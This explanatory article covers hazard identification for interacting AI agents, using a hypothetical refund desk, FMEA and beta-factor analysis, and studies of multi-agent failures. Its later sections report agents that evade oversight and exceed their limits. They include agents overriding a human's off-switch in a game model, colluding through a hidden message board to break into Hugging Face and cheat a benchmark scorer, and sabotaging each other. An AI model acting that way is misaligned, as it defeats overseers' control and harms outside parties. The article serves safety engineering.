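# How to identify hazards that arise from interactions between AI components

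## Composed AI systems, emergent behaviour and hazard identification

Hazard identification is the part of safety engineering that works out how a system could cause harm before anything goes wrong. Its older methods were developed for military hardware and chemical plants, and they mostly start from a part that breaks, such as a valve that sticks, or a quantity that drifts, such as rising pressure. An AI agent is an AI model that chooses and takes actions over several steps, for instance by calling software tools or messaging other agents. A composed AI system consists of several AI components, usually agents with tools and shared data, that work together or affect one another. The older methods' starting point suits AI agents poorly because a composed system can cause harm even when every agent in it does what its designers built it to do.

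Composed systems can be arranged in several ways. In a pipeline, each component passes its output to the next in a fixed order. In a hierarchy, one agent splits up a task, gives the pieces to specialised agents and assembles the results. The specialists rarely see the whole task, so if the top agent splits it badly, all of their work is affected. Other systems have no agent in charge. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes companies in which the personnel, finance and IT departments each run their own agent, and the agents interact only where their work or resources overlap. Real systems combine these arrangements. Reid and colleagues warn that even when one organisation controls every agent, agents that are safe individually can still be unsafe together.

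### The refund desk

A small hypothetical example shows how that can happen. An online shop handles refunds with four agents. The intake agent reads each customer's message and writes a summary. The policy agent reads the summary and decides whether the customer is eligible for a refund. The payment agent pays refunds of up to $500 by itself, but a human employee has to approve anything larger. The audit agent, built on the same underlying model as the policy agent, checks a sample of the decisions. All four agents read from and write to a shared notes store.

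The refund desk can go wrong in four ways that matter here. One is that a condition gets lost between agents. A customer writes that she will post her headphones back next week and would like her $200 once the shop has them. The intake agent's summary mentions only a return of headphones and a request for $200. The policy agent assumes the headphones have already been returned and approves the refund, and the payment agent pays it. The summary contains nothing false, and the approval is reasonable given the summary.

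The audit agent can also share the policy agent's error. Suppose the shop allows refunds for 30 days from delivery, but the model underlying both agents tends to count from the order date. The policy agent then refuses customers who are owed refunds, and the audit agent miscounts in the same way and approves the refusals. If each agent erred independently on 4% of cases, both would be wrong on about 0.16% of cases. If the same misreading causes all their errors, both are wrong on the same 4% of cases, and the audit finds none of the errors.

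Splitting a refund can also bypass human approval. Suppose a customer returns two items from one $900 order. The intake agent files two $450 requests, the policy agent approves each, and the payment agent pays each, so the refund is never sent to the person who should have approved the $900.

The last is a retry storm. A burst of traffic slows the notes store. Each agent waits a few seconds, gives up and tries again. This is sensible for one agent, but when all of them do it at once, they multiply the load and keep the store overloaded after the burst has passed.

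Two of these have close counterparts in experiments. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated company workflows with ten language models from seven vendors. In one workflow, five service agents could each compensate the same customer up to an individual limit, and the company capped the total. Payments exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs, and agents under stronger performance pressure paid more and checked the payment history less. Another workflow involved an 18% discount that a finance manager personally favoured but the pricing committee had not approved. In one run, a summary left out the lack of approval, the customer database then listed the request as reviewed, and the email to the customer presented the discount as approved. Across all runs of this workflow, 38 of 150 final emails misstated whether the discount had been approved or had gone to the committee.

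These workflows were designed to make the failures possible, so the rates are weak evidence of how often they would occur in a real company. They do show that recent models fail in these ways without an attacker. No model was safest across all five workflows, and a model's rank on one only weakly predicted its rank on another (mean rank correlation 0.36), so choosing a better model is not an obvious solution.

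### Losses, hazards and failures

Much of the vocabulary comes from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, and her colleague John Thomas. Their *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a loss as involving something that people with a stake in the system value, such as life, property, sensitive information or customer satisfaction. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. One hazard of the refund desk is "The shop pays out money without the approval its rules require." Whether a loss follows depends partly on things the shop does not control, such as whether the customer was honest. "The payment agent malfunctions" describes one cause of a hazard, not a hazard itself. Leveson and Thomas advise against starting from causes because analysts who do so easily overlook the less obvious ones.

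ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write technical standards, defines a hazard more loosely than Leveson and Thomas do, as any potential source of harm, but defines harm more narrowly, as damage to health, property or the environment. A wrongly refused refund barely fits that definition of harm. Leveson and Thomas's terms suit AI systems better, since much of what such systems put at risk is not physical.

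A failure mode is a particular way in which a component or system stops doing what it should, as when the intake agent returns an empty summary. A hazard can arise without any component failing. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the device and the ferries both worked, but the ferries' movement caused the device to disable the cars, and the ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived.

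That was an interaction failure, a harmful outcome that arises from how components affect one another and that testing each component alone would not show. Ma and colleagues define the idea in a way that a program or an investigator can check. They write τ for the record of a run (its messages, tool calls and results) and K for the policies, permissions and facts that applied. A function φ(τ, K) equals 1 if a given organisational rule held and 0 if it did not. For the split refund, the rule is that a human approves any refund above $500, and a ledger with two unapproved payments of $450 on one order gives φ = 0. To classify a broken rule as an interaction failure, the investigator must also find the point where the agents' work met, show how that interaction contributed to the breach, and cite the steps in the record that connect the two. This definition is slightly wider than the usual one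 because it includes handovers that only amplify or pass on one agent's internal error, which a test of that agent might have caught.

According to Leveson and Thomas, testing parts separately and adding up the results works when the components operate independently, behave the same alone as in the whole, have no feedback loops between them, and interact in ways that analysts can examine two at a time. The refund desk meets none of these conditions. Its policy and audit agents share a model, so their errors are not independent. A policy agent that testers feed with full customer messages will not behave like one that receives only summaries. Retries are a feedback loop. The split refund looks fine at every handover, and the problem shows only along the whole path from intake to payment, where two permitted sums of $450 add up to an unapproved $900.

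Training each agent to behave well may not make the whole system safe. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) hypothesises that when feedback and collective incentives dominate, even perfectly aligning every agent cannot prevent the system from failing. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) examines how responsibility becomes diluted in teams whose members have each had alignment training.

### What "emergent" means here

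People often use "emergent" to describe behaviour that arises from interactions between components, but the word has no single accepted definition, according to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025). In writing about language models, it usually refers to an ability that appears abruptly as models grow, which is a property of single models and has little to do with interaction. For example, on a test of three-digit addition, a model with 13 billion parameters scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored 80%.

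Emergent behaviour is used here in the systems engineering sense, meaning behaviour of the whole that tests of the parts do not show. *Emergence*, an article by Adcock, Jackson and colleagues in a reference work for systems engineers, gives the 2003 North American blackout as an example. The shutdown cascaded from one part of the grid to the next although no equipment had failed.

Adcock and colleagues distinguish surprises that somebody could have predicted but did not think of from properties that nobody could derive from the parts. The refund desk's failures are all of the first kind. The split refund seems obvious once somebody has described it, and the purpose of hazard identification is to get somebody to describe it before a customer finds it.

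### Identifying, estimating, mitigating

Hazard identification is one of several steps in managing risk. ISO/IEC's sequence is to identify each hazard, estimate and evaluate the risk (the combination of the probability of harm and its severity), and reduce the risk if it is not tolerable. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, follows much the same order. Companies identify risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable, and mitigate them if not. Terms differ between documents. ISO/IEC counts identification as part of "risk analysis", while Reid and colleagues, who follow a different ISO standard, use "analysis" only for the step after identification.

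In the split refund example, identification is complete once someone has written down that the shop can pay more than $500 without approval by paying in parts. Estimation covers how often this happens and what it costs. Making the payment tool add up everything already paid on an order is mitigation.

Someone can correct a poor risk estimate later because the hazard is already on the list, but no one estimates or guards against a hazard that was never identified. The natural way to judge an identification method is therefore by its coverage, the share of a system's real hazards that it finds. Coverage is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of hazards to compare against.

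### Methods that read and methods that run

Five methods do most of the work, and a sixth, FRAM, deals with failures in which nothing breaks.

- FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis): analysts go through the components, list the ways each could fail, and trace what each failure would do to the system.
- HAZOP (hazard and operability study): a team applies guide words such as "no", "more" or "late" to each part of a design and asks what the resulting deviation could cause.
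- STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis): analysts draw who directs whom and what feedback comes back, then look for commands that would lead to a hazard if someone gave, withheld or mistimed them.
- Red-teaming: people or models deliberately try to make the system fail.
- Simulation: researchers run the agents together in an artificial environment and see which failures appear.
- FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method): analysts describe how the everyday variations of several activities could combine into a bad outcome.

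FMEA, HAZOP, STPA and FRAM are desk methods, in which analysts reason from a description of a system that need not exist yet. Leveson and Thomas recommend beginning STPA while a design is still a concept, because late changes are expensive. Red-teaming and simulation require the running system or a working copy of it.

This difference affects which hazards a team is likely to find. A careful reader of the refund desk's design could spot the split refund in an afternoon, because the design specifies a $500 limit but no running total. The design doesn't show the 30-day miscount, so a reader could at most notice that the policy and audit agents share a model and ask what follows if that model is wrong. Running the system would expose the miscount only if some test orders arrive late enough for the two dates to matter and the failure detector works. A failure detector is the rule, model or person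 that decides whether a run contains a failure. Another copy of the same model would be a bad detector because it could make the same mistake.

Adcock and colleagues note that some emergent behaviour goes unobserved until engineers simulate or test the system, or until the system meets an unforeseen situation in operation. Safety engineers were already using simulation to look for such behaviour before language-model agents appeared. In *Composite Hazard Analysis of System of Systems for Mixed-traffic Automation*, Ali and Punnekkat describe one such technique, SimHAZAN. Analysts simulate many interacting machines, make some of them behave abnormally, and search the logs for the causes of accidents. Its developers had applied it only to a small example.

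### What strains the older methods

Three properties of AI agents cause problems for methods designed for machinery. The most visible is that an agent can act differently when it gets the same input twice, because a language model generates its output by random sampling. Reid and colleagues add that small changes of input, such as a rephrased request or a variant spelling, can alter an agent's performance dramatically. One run without a failure therefore proves little, and a table with a single row for "the intake agent drops a condition" doesn't show whether that happens on one message in ten or one in ten thousand.

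The lack of a full specification may be the deeper problem. Analysts using FMEA must know what a component should do before they can list the ways it might not, and those using HAZOP need an intended design against which to identify deviations. An agent's instructions are a page or two of prose that leave most situations open. Ordinary software already had a milder form of this problem. Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that most software-related losses come from programs that did exactly what their developers intended, where the intention was wrong or incomplete. Leveson devised the theory behind STPA and is arguing for its use, but the point does not depend on the choice of method. Hawkins, in *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, likewise tells analysts of self-driving cars to look for mistakes in the specification and failed interactions with the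 driver or surroundings, as well as malfunctions.

People may not even agree on what the right outcome of an AI system would be. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) contrasts this with aircraft, where everyone accepts that a crash is unsafe. The paper reports trying STPA on three AI systems, including a sepsis warning tool and image generators. The steps of the method carried over but needed adapting to opaque models and uncertain capabilities. Composing several systems makes specification harder still because, as Ali and Punnekkat observe, engineers cannot write the systems' joint behaviour into the specification of each one.

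Finally, agents change often. A developer can quickly rewrite a prompt, and a vendor can replace the underlying model. Leveson notes that accidents usually follow a change in a system or its surroundings, and Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations retest any agent after an update. At the refund desk, one new model version changes the policy agent and the audit agent on the same day, so the previous week's hazard analysis no longer describes the system in use.

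## Interaction failures documented in systems of AI agents

Knowing which hazards exist makes it easier to judge whether a method finds them. The refund desk's failures are hypothetical, but by late 2026 there was a good deal of evidence about how real systems of agents fail. It ranges from labelled logs of failed tasks to an intrusion into another company's servers that hundreds of agents carried out together.

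### Six failure modes from the Gradient Institute

In July 2025, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute in Australia listed six failure modes for companies that control all of their own agents. The examples in the table are also theirs and are hypothetical.

| Failure mode | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | One agent makes an unexpected mistake and later agents build on it without questioning it | A forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units on a chart as 105K, and other agents order materials and book trucks for 105,000 |
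| Inter-agent communication failure | A message loses information, or means something different to its recipient | An engineering agent calls a substation "stable", a publicity agent announces that power is back, and the surge in demand causes another blackout |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on the same or similar models fail on the same inputs | Five fraud-detection agents all miss one new scheme |
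| Conformity bias | Agents adopt and reinforce one another's errors | A planning panel falls in behind one agent's enthusiasm for social media |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent makes wrong assumptions about what other agents know or will do | One agent orders stock for a surge in demand while another raises prices by 250%, which ends the surge |
| Mixed motive dynamics | Agents pursue their own targets and reach a result that is bad for the organisation | Agents for different departments agree on a shared deadline that suits none of them |

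Monoculture collapse and conformity bias can look the same in a log, since in both cases several agents agree on something false. But only conformity bias requires contact between the agents. The refund desk's audit agent would miscount the 30 days even if it never saw the policy agent's decision, because both run on the same model. A developer could tell the two failures apart by asking each agent for its answer before it sees the others'. If those answers are already wrong in the same way, keeping the agents apart won't prevent the error.

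Some of these mechanisms have occurred in practice. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes groups of agents that jointly estimated a probability. In one case, criticism from peers eliminated a correct minority view. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones produced a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. As an example of conflicting goals, Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* mentions an Anthropic experiment in which agents with different plans for one codebase sabotaged each other.

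Reid and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete. They concentrated on unreliable agents and mostly set aside deceptive ones. The list omits two mechanisms that later became prominent: agents that communicate through an unplanned channel, and teams in which each member leaves safety to the others.

### What labelled logs contain

Cemri, Pan and colleagues introduced MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, in 2025. Human experts closely analysed 150 traces, each the full record of one run, and sorted the failures into 14 modes. Annotators who applied the definitions independently reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a language model then took over the labelling and that its labels agreed closely with the experts'. The collection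 holds 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026).

MAST has three groups of failure modes: system design issues, inter-agent misalignment and task verification. Many of these modes are not interaction failures in the sense used here, because testing one agent alone could reveal them. The table sorts the modes by that criterion, which involves some judgement.

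| | System design issues | Inter-agent misalignment | Task verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a second agent | None | Withholding information; ignoring another agent's input | None |
| Depends on the case | None | Not asking for clarification; drifting off the task | Checking incompletely or not at all; checking incorrectly |
| A lone agent can do it | Disobeying the task; disobeying its role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop | Restarting the conversation; acting against its own reasoning | Stopping too early |

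Only two of MAST's fourteen failure modes always require a second agent. For some others, including the verification modes, it depends on the case. Testing the audit agent alone would expose the fault if it approves a bad refund because it can't count days, but not if it approves one because the intake agent's summary left out the customer's condition. MAST's own grouping is a poor guide to which failures need a second agent. It puts acting against one's own reasoning under inter-agent misalignment, although *LumiMAS* (2025) explains that mode as an inconsistency between an agent's reasoning and its behaviour, which needs no other agent.

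The frequency of a failure mode is a poor guide to how much damage it does. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to runs of an investigation system and found that, with Gemini 3 Flash, agents repeated steps in 71% of failed runs but also in 59% of successful ones. Incorrect checking was much more strongly associated with failure, appearing in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Agents ignored another agent's input in only 1.9% of runs, but interaction failures could still be common, because a person or model reading a log can only label what is visible there. For example, the refund desk's lost condition would appear in a log as a truthful summary followed by a reasonable approval.

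Sample size also affects which failures a study finds. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 26 detailed types. Random samples of 50 runs contained all the broad categories but only about 81% of the detailed types. Sycophancy and poor information sharing, which both matter a lot for interaction, were among the slowest to appear. MAST's 150 traces were probably enough to find its three groups but may well have missed rarer modes.

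MAST also reflects the systems it was based on, in which agents shared a workspace and an orchestrator, the component that directs the others. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that keep their own private information and act for different people. Three MAST failure modes (repeating steps, losing the history and restarting the conversation) do not arise in these systems, which also have some failures that MAST does not include. A company whose agents negotiate with a supplier's agents would therefore need a different checklist.

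A fault catalogue organised by component can miss failures in coordination between agents. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) sorted 385 faults from 40 open-source projects into 34 types according to where in the system they arose. The most common root causes were mismatched data formats (28.0%) and changes in outside software that the projects relied on (21.9%). In a survey of 145 developers, 83.8% said the catalogue covered the faults they had met, but their suggested additions included multi-agent coordination.

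### Teams that do worse than a single agent

All of these catalogues start from runs that someone already regards as failures. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares a single agent with a team running on the same model, both given the same tasks. Ten of the twelve tasks asked for a consulting proposal in a situation based on a real US enforcement action. In one, a bank wants to increase its profits from loans. The other two tasks asked for software, one for a policy for treating sepsis patients and one for a news recommender. A model graded the proposals for ethics with a rubric adapted from the constitution that Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow.

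Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. On the consulting tasks, teams scored 2.92 points lower for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of this gap came from single agents refusing more often, but 2.27 points remained after the researchers removed the refusals. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also rated the teams' proposals less ethical (0.38 against 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1). Their ratings correlated only moderately with the model's ratings (0.57), so the existence of the gap is better established than its size.

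The transcripts suggest why the agents' good intentions had little effect. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not consider ethics. Agents that raised objections by email got no response, and their colleagues then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a ranking strategy that maximised misinformation, and a second agent approved it despite having written a more balanced one itself. The organisation's structure made little difference across 90 randomly sampled designs.

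The ethics gap depended heavily on the model. With Opus 4.5, it fell from 0.483 to 0.045 (on a scale from 0 to 1) on the consulting tasks and from 0.154 to 0.007 on sepsis, but it did not shrink on the news task. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed a gap in only some scenarios, and both single agents and teams scored low.

Four of the same researchers looked for the cause in *Aligning AI Teams*. They tested five Claude models, running each arrangement about 30 times. The team had a project manager, who split up the work, and eight coders, who could not message one another. In the sepsis task, the agents had to build a program that decides which patients to treat. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average, with treatment costing $4,000 and discharge $500. No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to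 treat at least 27 people, which brings the average to $1,445 even with no false alarms. The agents therefore had to choose which goal to give up.

Teams sacrificed patients more often. The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents with Mythos Preview, the most capable model, and about 35 points lower with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The two weaker models showed gaps of 5 points or less. On the news task the order changed, and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, against 12 to 17 for the others. A good result on one task therefore says little about the next, and Opus 4.5's near-perfect result on sepsis did not carry over to its successors. (The two studies used different set-ups, so that comparison is rough.)

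The researchers attribute this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group assumes that the problem is someone else's. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents caught on average 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams, but the difference fell to 4 points when the researchers controlled for those three behaviours. This evidence is fairly strong but has two weaknesses. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its labels even though it had to support them with quotations. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

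Many obvious remedies failed. On the sepsis task, none of these reliably brought teams back to the level of a single agent:

- a group chat, although it partly helped the two most capable models;
- review of each coder's work, whether by dedicated reviewers, other coders or the manager;
- the same reviews with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system;
- telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety;
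- requiring coders to report safety concerns to the manager.

Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. Having the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work also worked better, though less consistently. Combining the two was the most reliable approach and left a sizeable gap (8 points) only on the news task with Opus 4.6. The safety lead made testing and fixing more common, while the specification barely affected either and apparently just made each coder more cautious. An ethics lead with authority over the team also helped on the consulting tasks.

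Failed remedies are at least as useful to a hazard analyst as successful ones. These peer reviewers mostly did not help, even though Reid and colleagues suggest that conformity is more likely when no agent has the job of checking or criticising. An analyst who sees "peer review" in a design document could therefore be wrong to count it as a safeguard. For the refund desk, it is better to ask which agent has to make sure that a customer's total refund is right, and none of them does.

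The study's design limits how far this generalises. Every model came from Anthropic, and the researchers built the conflict between safety and cost into the tasks. They also used the single agent as the standard of good behaviour, which is reasonable for missed sepsis but less obviously so in other cases.

### When agents stop waiting for approval

A mathematical result shows a similar gap for corrigibility, which is an agent's willingness to let people oversee it and switch it off. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, build on an existing model of one agent that can act, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. The agent is unsure how much its action is worth, and its belief follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The person knows the true value u but makes mistakes, approving the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−u/β)).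 A larger β means a more erratic person. The agent prefers to wait exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ²/2β.

An agent defers to a person when it is unsure enough about its own judgement and the person is reliable enough. Agrawal and colleagues call an agent individually corrigible if it prefers to wait when every other agent is off.

In the example, two agents each control one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with σ² and β both equal to 1. If the other agent is off, each agent expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from acting, so it waits. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the total value is 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. For each combination of choices, the table lists the value agent 1 expects, followed by the value agent 2 expects. Switching off is never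 the best choice in this example.

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If both agents are waiting, Agent 1 does slightly better by overriding the manager (0.41 instead of 0.39). Agent 2 then does better by overriding too (0.10 instead of 0.03), and after that neither gains by going back to waiting. Both overriding is the only pure Nash equilibrium, meaning the only stable outcome in which each agent makes a definite choice. By their own estimates, both agents end up worse off than if they had both waited. Each agent is trying to prevent the manager from running only the other's campaign, which the agent expects to lose money.

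Whether individually corrigible agents form a corrigible group depends on how the values of their actions combine. If the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, the group is always corrigible, however many agents it has. Other agents' actions then add the same amount to each of an agent's options, so they cannot change which option is best. A small departure from additivity can be enough to make the group incorrigible. With σ² and β equal to 1, an agent waits as long as the expected value of its action is no more than 0.5. An agent whose action has an expected value of 0.4 would wait, but a bonus of 0.15 for acting together raises that value to 0.55, and the agent acts without asking.

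The result depends on strong assumptions. The agents choose at the same moment, cannot communicate, and know each other's beliefs, which never change. In the advertising example, each agent was also corrigible by a margin of only 0.01 to begin with, although Agrawal and colleagues report the effect with several other ways of combining values. Language-model agents do not calculate expected payoffs like this, so the result can't predict how often a real system would bypass its overseers. It does suggest checking actions whose value depends on what another agent does, for instance because both agents draw on the same budget. The refund desk's two $450 payments are an example, since each is harmless only if the other is not made.

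### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent was supposed to work alone on a task from a benchmark called ExploitGym. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. Agents that got stuck found that they could leave notes for one another in an internal service meant only for installing software, and they began using it as a message board.

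METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two of the evaluator's staff members and a Redwood Research researcher, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Around 700 of the agents took part in the attack. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the group.

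Agents also influenced one another's decisions. One agent had concluded that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and continued. Other agents left the board because they considered the activity unethical, and OpenAI reports that some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data.

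OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. One of its teams saw an agent using a message board in late May, during training. In early July the agents' activity crashed the shared service, and engineers rebuilt it, which erased the board. The people leading the response did not know the board existed, and by July 8 the agents had made another. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the intrusion until July 20, about a week after the attack peaked.

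OpenAI says that these tests did not use the system prompts, safety classifiers and automatic review of actions that protect its public products, and that the monitors that read its models' reasoning were not running. Anderson writes that OpenAI disabled the monitoring intentionally, a stronger claim than OpenAI makes. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the production system prompt and surrounding software could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. It also estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using lessons from the incident.

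A diagram of the intended system would have shown no connection between these agents, so an analyst who checked only the connections would have missed the problem. A list of everything that more than one agent can write to is a more useful starting point. At the refund desk, that list would include the notes store. The problem also occurs outside OpenAI. Anderson reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across separate runs through public code repositories.

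When the main reports appeared on August 26, 2026, OpenAI had not disclosed the prompt it gave the agents, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Anderson adds that nobody outside the company knew how much alignment training the models had received. The accounts also emphasize different motives for the attack. OpenAI says a primary motive was to search for solutions online. METR found that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers they had got by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating.

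It is also hard to say how much of the harm came from interaction. Anderson notes that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the board may have corrupted agents or only given them an excuse. This is hard to settle from METR's data because the investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read them.

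## FMEA and failures shared between components

FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis), the oldest of the desk methods, starts from a part that fails, but many of the failures described so far did not start with a failed part. The standard method misses some of them completely, though a few changes to it help with others.

Florida International University (2012) teaches FMEA as a job for a team of five to seven people, including outside suppliers. (For the refund desk, the most important supplier is the company behind the model, which is unlikely to send anyone.) The team works through these steps:

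1. List the components and what each is supposed to do.
2. For each component, list two or three failure modes.
3. For each failure mode, write down at least one effect on the system.
4. Write down at least one cause, and a way to prevent it.
5. Score the failure mode for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection, usually from 1 to 10. A high detection score is bad, because it means that existing checks will probably miss the failure.
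6. Multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number, and deal with the highest numbers first.

Three rows for the refund desk might look like this, with invented scores.

| Component | Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Existing check | S × O × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake agent | Leaves a customer's condition out of the summary | The shop pays before it has the goods | Long, rambling message | Audit agent rechecks some decisions, using the summary | 5 × 5 × 9 = 225 |
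| Policy agent | Counts the 30 days from the order date | The shop refuses customers who are owed refunds | Habit of the underlying model | Audit agent rechecks some decisions | 6 × 4 × 4 = 96 |
| Payment agent | Pays the same refund twice | The shop loses money | Payment tool times out and the agent tries again | Bookkeeper checks the ledger daily | 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 |

The detection score of 4 in the second row is too low because the audit agent is not an independent check. It runs on the same model and miscounts in the same way. The score should be close to 10, and a score of 10 would raise the row's total from 96 to 240 and move it to the top of the list.

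The risk priority number has problems even when every score is right. Suppose the payment agent could send one customer's bank details to another (9 × 2 × 5), and the intake agent often misspells customers' names (2 × 9 × 5). Both rows score 90, but the shop should fix the first before launch and can fix the second later. The scores are also only rankings, so a severity of 8 isn't twice as bad as a 4, and it is unclear what multiplying them measures.

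Car makers rely heavily on FMEA and have long known about this weakness. The manual from AIAG (2008), a US car industry group, suggested not using the number as the main measure of risk. According to Quality Digest (2020), the older approach also required attention to any failure mode with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its total. That rule would catch the leaked bank details but miss a row scored 8 × 2 × 5. AIAG (2019), a joint handbook with the group's German counterpart, replaced the number with "action priority", a set of tables that gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection.

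### Why the split refund gets no row

Better scoring doesn't help with a hazard that is missing from the table. In the split refund, every agent does what it should, so an analyst who asks how each one could fail will not list the hazard.

Analysts can also list functions instead of parts in an FMEA. For example, if one function of the refund desk is "a human approves any refund above $500", then "no human approves it" is a failure mode. This works if someone thinks to list a function that no single component performs, but a list of components does little to prompt the idea.

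FMEA also considers faults one at a time, so each row describes what happens when one thing fails and everything else works. This keeps the table manageable, because 40 failure modes need only 40 rows but form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. Considering faults separately is reasonable when they are rare and unrelated, since two would seldom occur together. But the policy agent and the audit agent always miscount together when their errors come from the same misreading.

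### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have a simple way to allow for shared causes, called the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share β of each component's failures has a cause that affects all the components at once, and that the rest happen independently. If each of two components fails with probability p, both fail with a probability of about

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

Suppose the policy agent and the audit agent each err on 5% of cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.05², or 0.25%, of cases. If 40% of the errors have a shared cause, both are wrong on 0.4 × 0.05 + (0.6 × 0.05)², or about 2.1%, of cases, which is more than eight times as many. The audit agent then misses about 42% of the policy agent's errors in the cases it checks, instead of 5%. Nearly all of the 2.1% comes from errors with a shared cause, so reducing each agent's independent errors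 would barely improve the audit.

### How often agents fail together

The 40% above is an illustration, and some measured values are much higher. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) warns against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that they fail independently. It cites an experiment in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) that put 18,000 retail and finance tasks, such as applying a refund policy, through pairs of agents. The first agent handed its work to the second, and ordinary code, not a model, checked whether each agent had broken a rule. The first agent always ran on Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, while the second agent's model varied.

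| Second agent's model | First agent fails | Second agent fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, observed | Share of first agent's failures where the second also fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small (same model) | 39.4% | 37.2% | 14.6% | 36.3% | 92% |
| Ministral 8B (same vendor) | 39.3% | 50.8% | 19.9% | 38.2% | 97% |
| Gemma 3 12B (different vendor) | 37.9% | 36.9% | 14.0% | 33.1% | 87% |

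When both agents ran on the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where either did. With p set to the average of the two agents' failure rates, the beta-factor formula gives a β of about 0.95 for this pair and about 0.88 for the Gemma pair. β covers any reason for failing together, including tasks that are hard for every model, so these values don't show that the shared model caused nearly every failure. A bad handover can also spoil the second agent's work. But Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested agents that worked without seeing each other's output, and pairs on the same model still both failed on about 83% of the tasks where either did.

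Switching the second agent to a different model clearly weakened the statistical association between failures in all three arrangements tested. Also switching vendors made no consistent difference. But the practical gain looks small. An auditor needs to be right when the first agent is wrong, and even Gemma failed in 87% of the cases where the first agent failed. Ministral did worse than an identical copy by this measure because it is a weaker model that failed on half of all tasks. The experiment's main weakness is that changing the model changed both how often the second agent failed and which tasks it failed on.

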